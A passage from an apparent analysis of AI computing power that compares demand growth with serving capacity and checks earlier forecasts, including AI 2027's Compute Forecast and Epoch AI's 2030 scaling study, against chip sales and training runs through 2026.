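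Paying customers also compete for those chips. Epoch AI found that several rough measures of demand for AI output were growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve it was growing 3.4-fold. A developer short of chips would have to raise prices, serve smaller models or take computing power away from research.

A slowdown is therefore more likely to delay AI progress than to stop it. Even with flat capex, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for several years, and each new generation would be better than the last. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) lists automated research, a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons for a departure from past trends.

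### How earlier forecasts have done

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, predicted that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25 times a year, rising tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027 to 100 million H100e. Its H100e unit is based on processing performance, which is close enough to 8-bit speed for a rough comparison.

The forecast started from 10 million H100e, close to the roughly 9.4 million that companies had sold by the end of March 2025. At the predicted rate, the total would reach 34 million in September 2026, whereas multiplying the 16 million sold by September 2025 by Li's growth factor of 2.6 gives about 42 million. The forecast was therefore about 20% too low for chips sold, but almost exactly right for chips in operation if installation takes three months. Total sales would reach 100 million by the forecast date even if they only doubled each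 year from here.

The accompanying scenario was less accurate about individual models. In it, a leading company trains a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2026, ten times the largest public estimate for any model so far.

A longer-range forecast from the same group, the AI Futures Project, put AI capacity at 435 GW by 2030, which looks too high. Capacity would have to grow 1.9 times a year for four years from about 34 GW in December 2026, about as fast as power for new chips is growing now. Europe 2031 assumes slower growth and reports that the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work does too. McKinsey's figure of 156 GW would require growth of only about 1.5 times a year.

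Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined in August 2024 whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were likely to be possible by 2030. This was a judgement of feasibility, not a prediction, but we can still compare actual training runs with a path to that figure. If compute grows fourfold a year and reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030, the path passes through 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra used 1.7 times that amount. Grok 4 was at about five times the path's level in July 2025, so the lead has shrunk. Reaching the 2030 figure from GPT-6 Astra would take growth of about 3.5 times a year, which is almost exactly how fast training compute would grow once runs stop getting longer.

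The study has been less accurate about which limit comes first. It predicted that power would limit scaling before chip manufacturing did, but in 2026 buyers with sites and electricity have been waiting for memory and packaging. The predicted order could still prove right later in the decade, when each year's new chips will need much more power.
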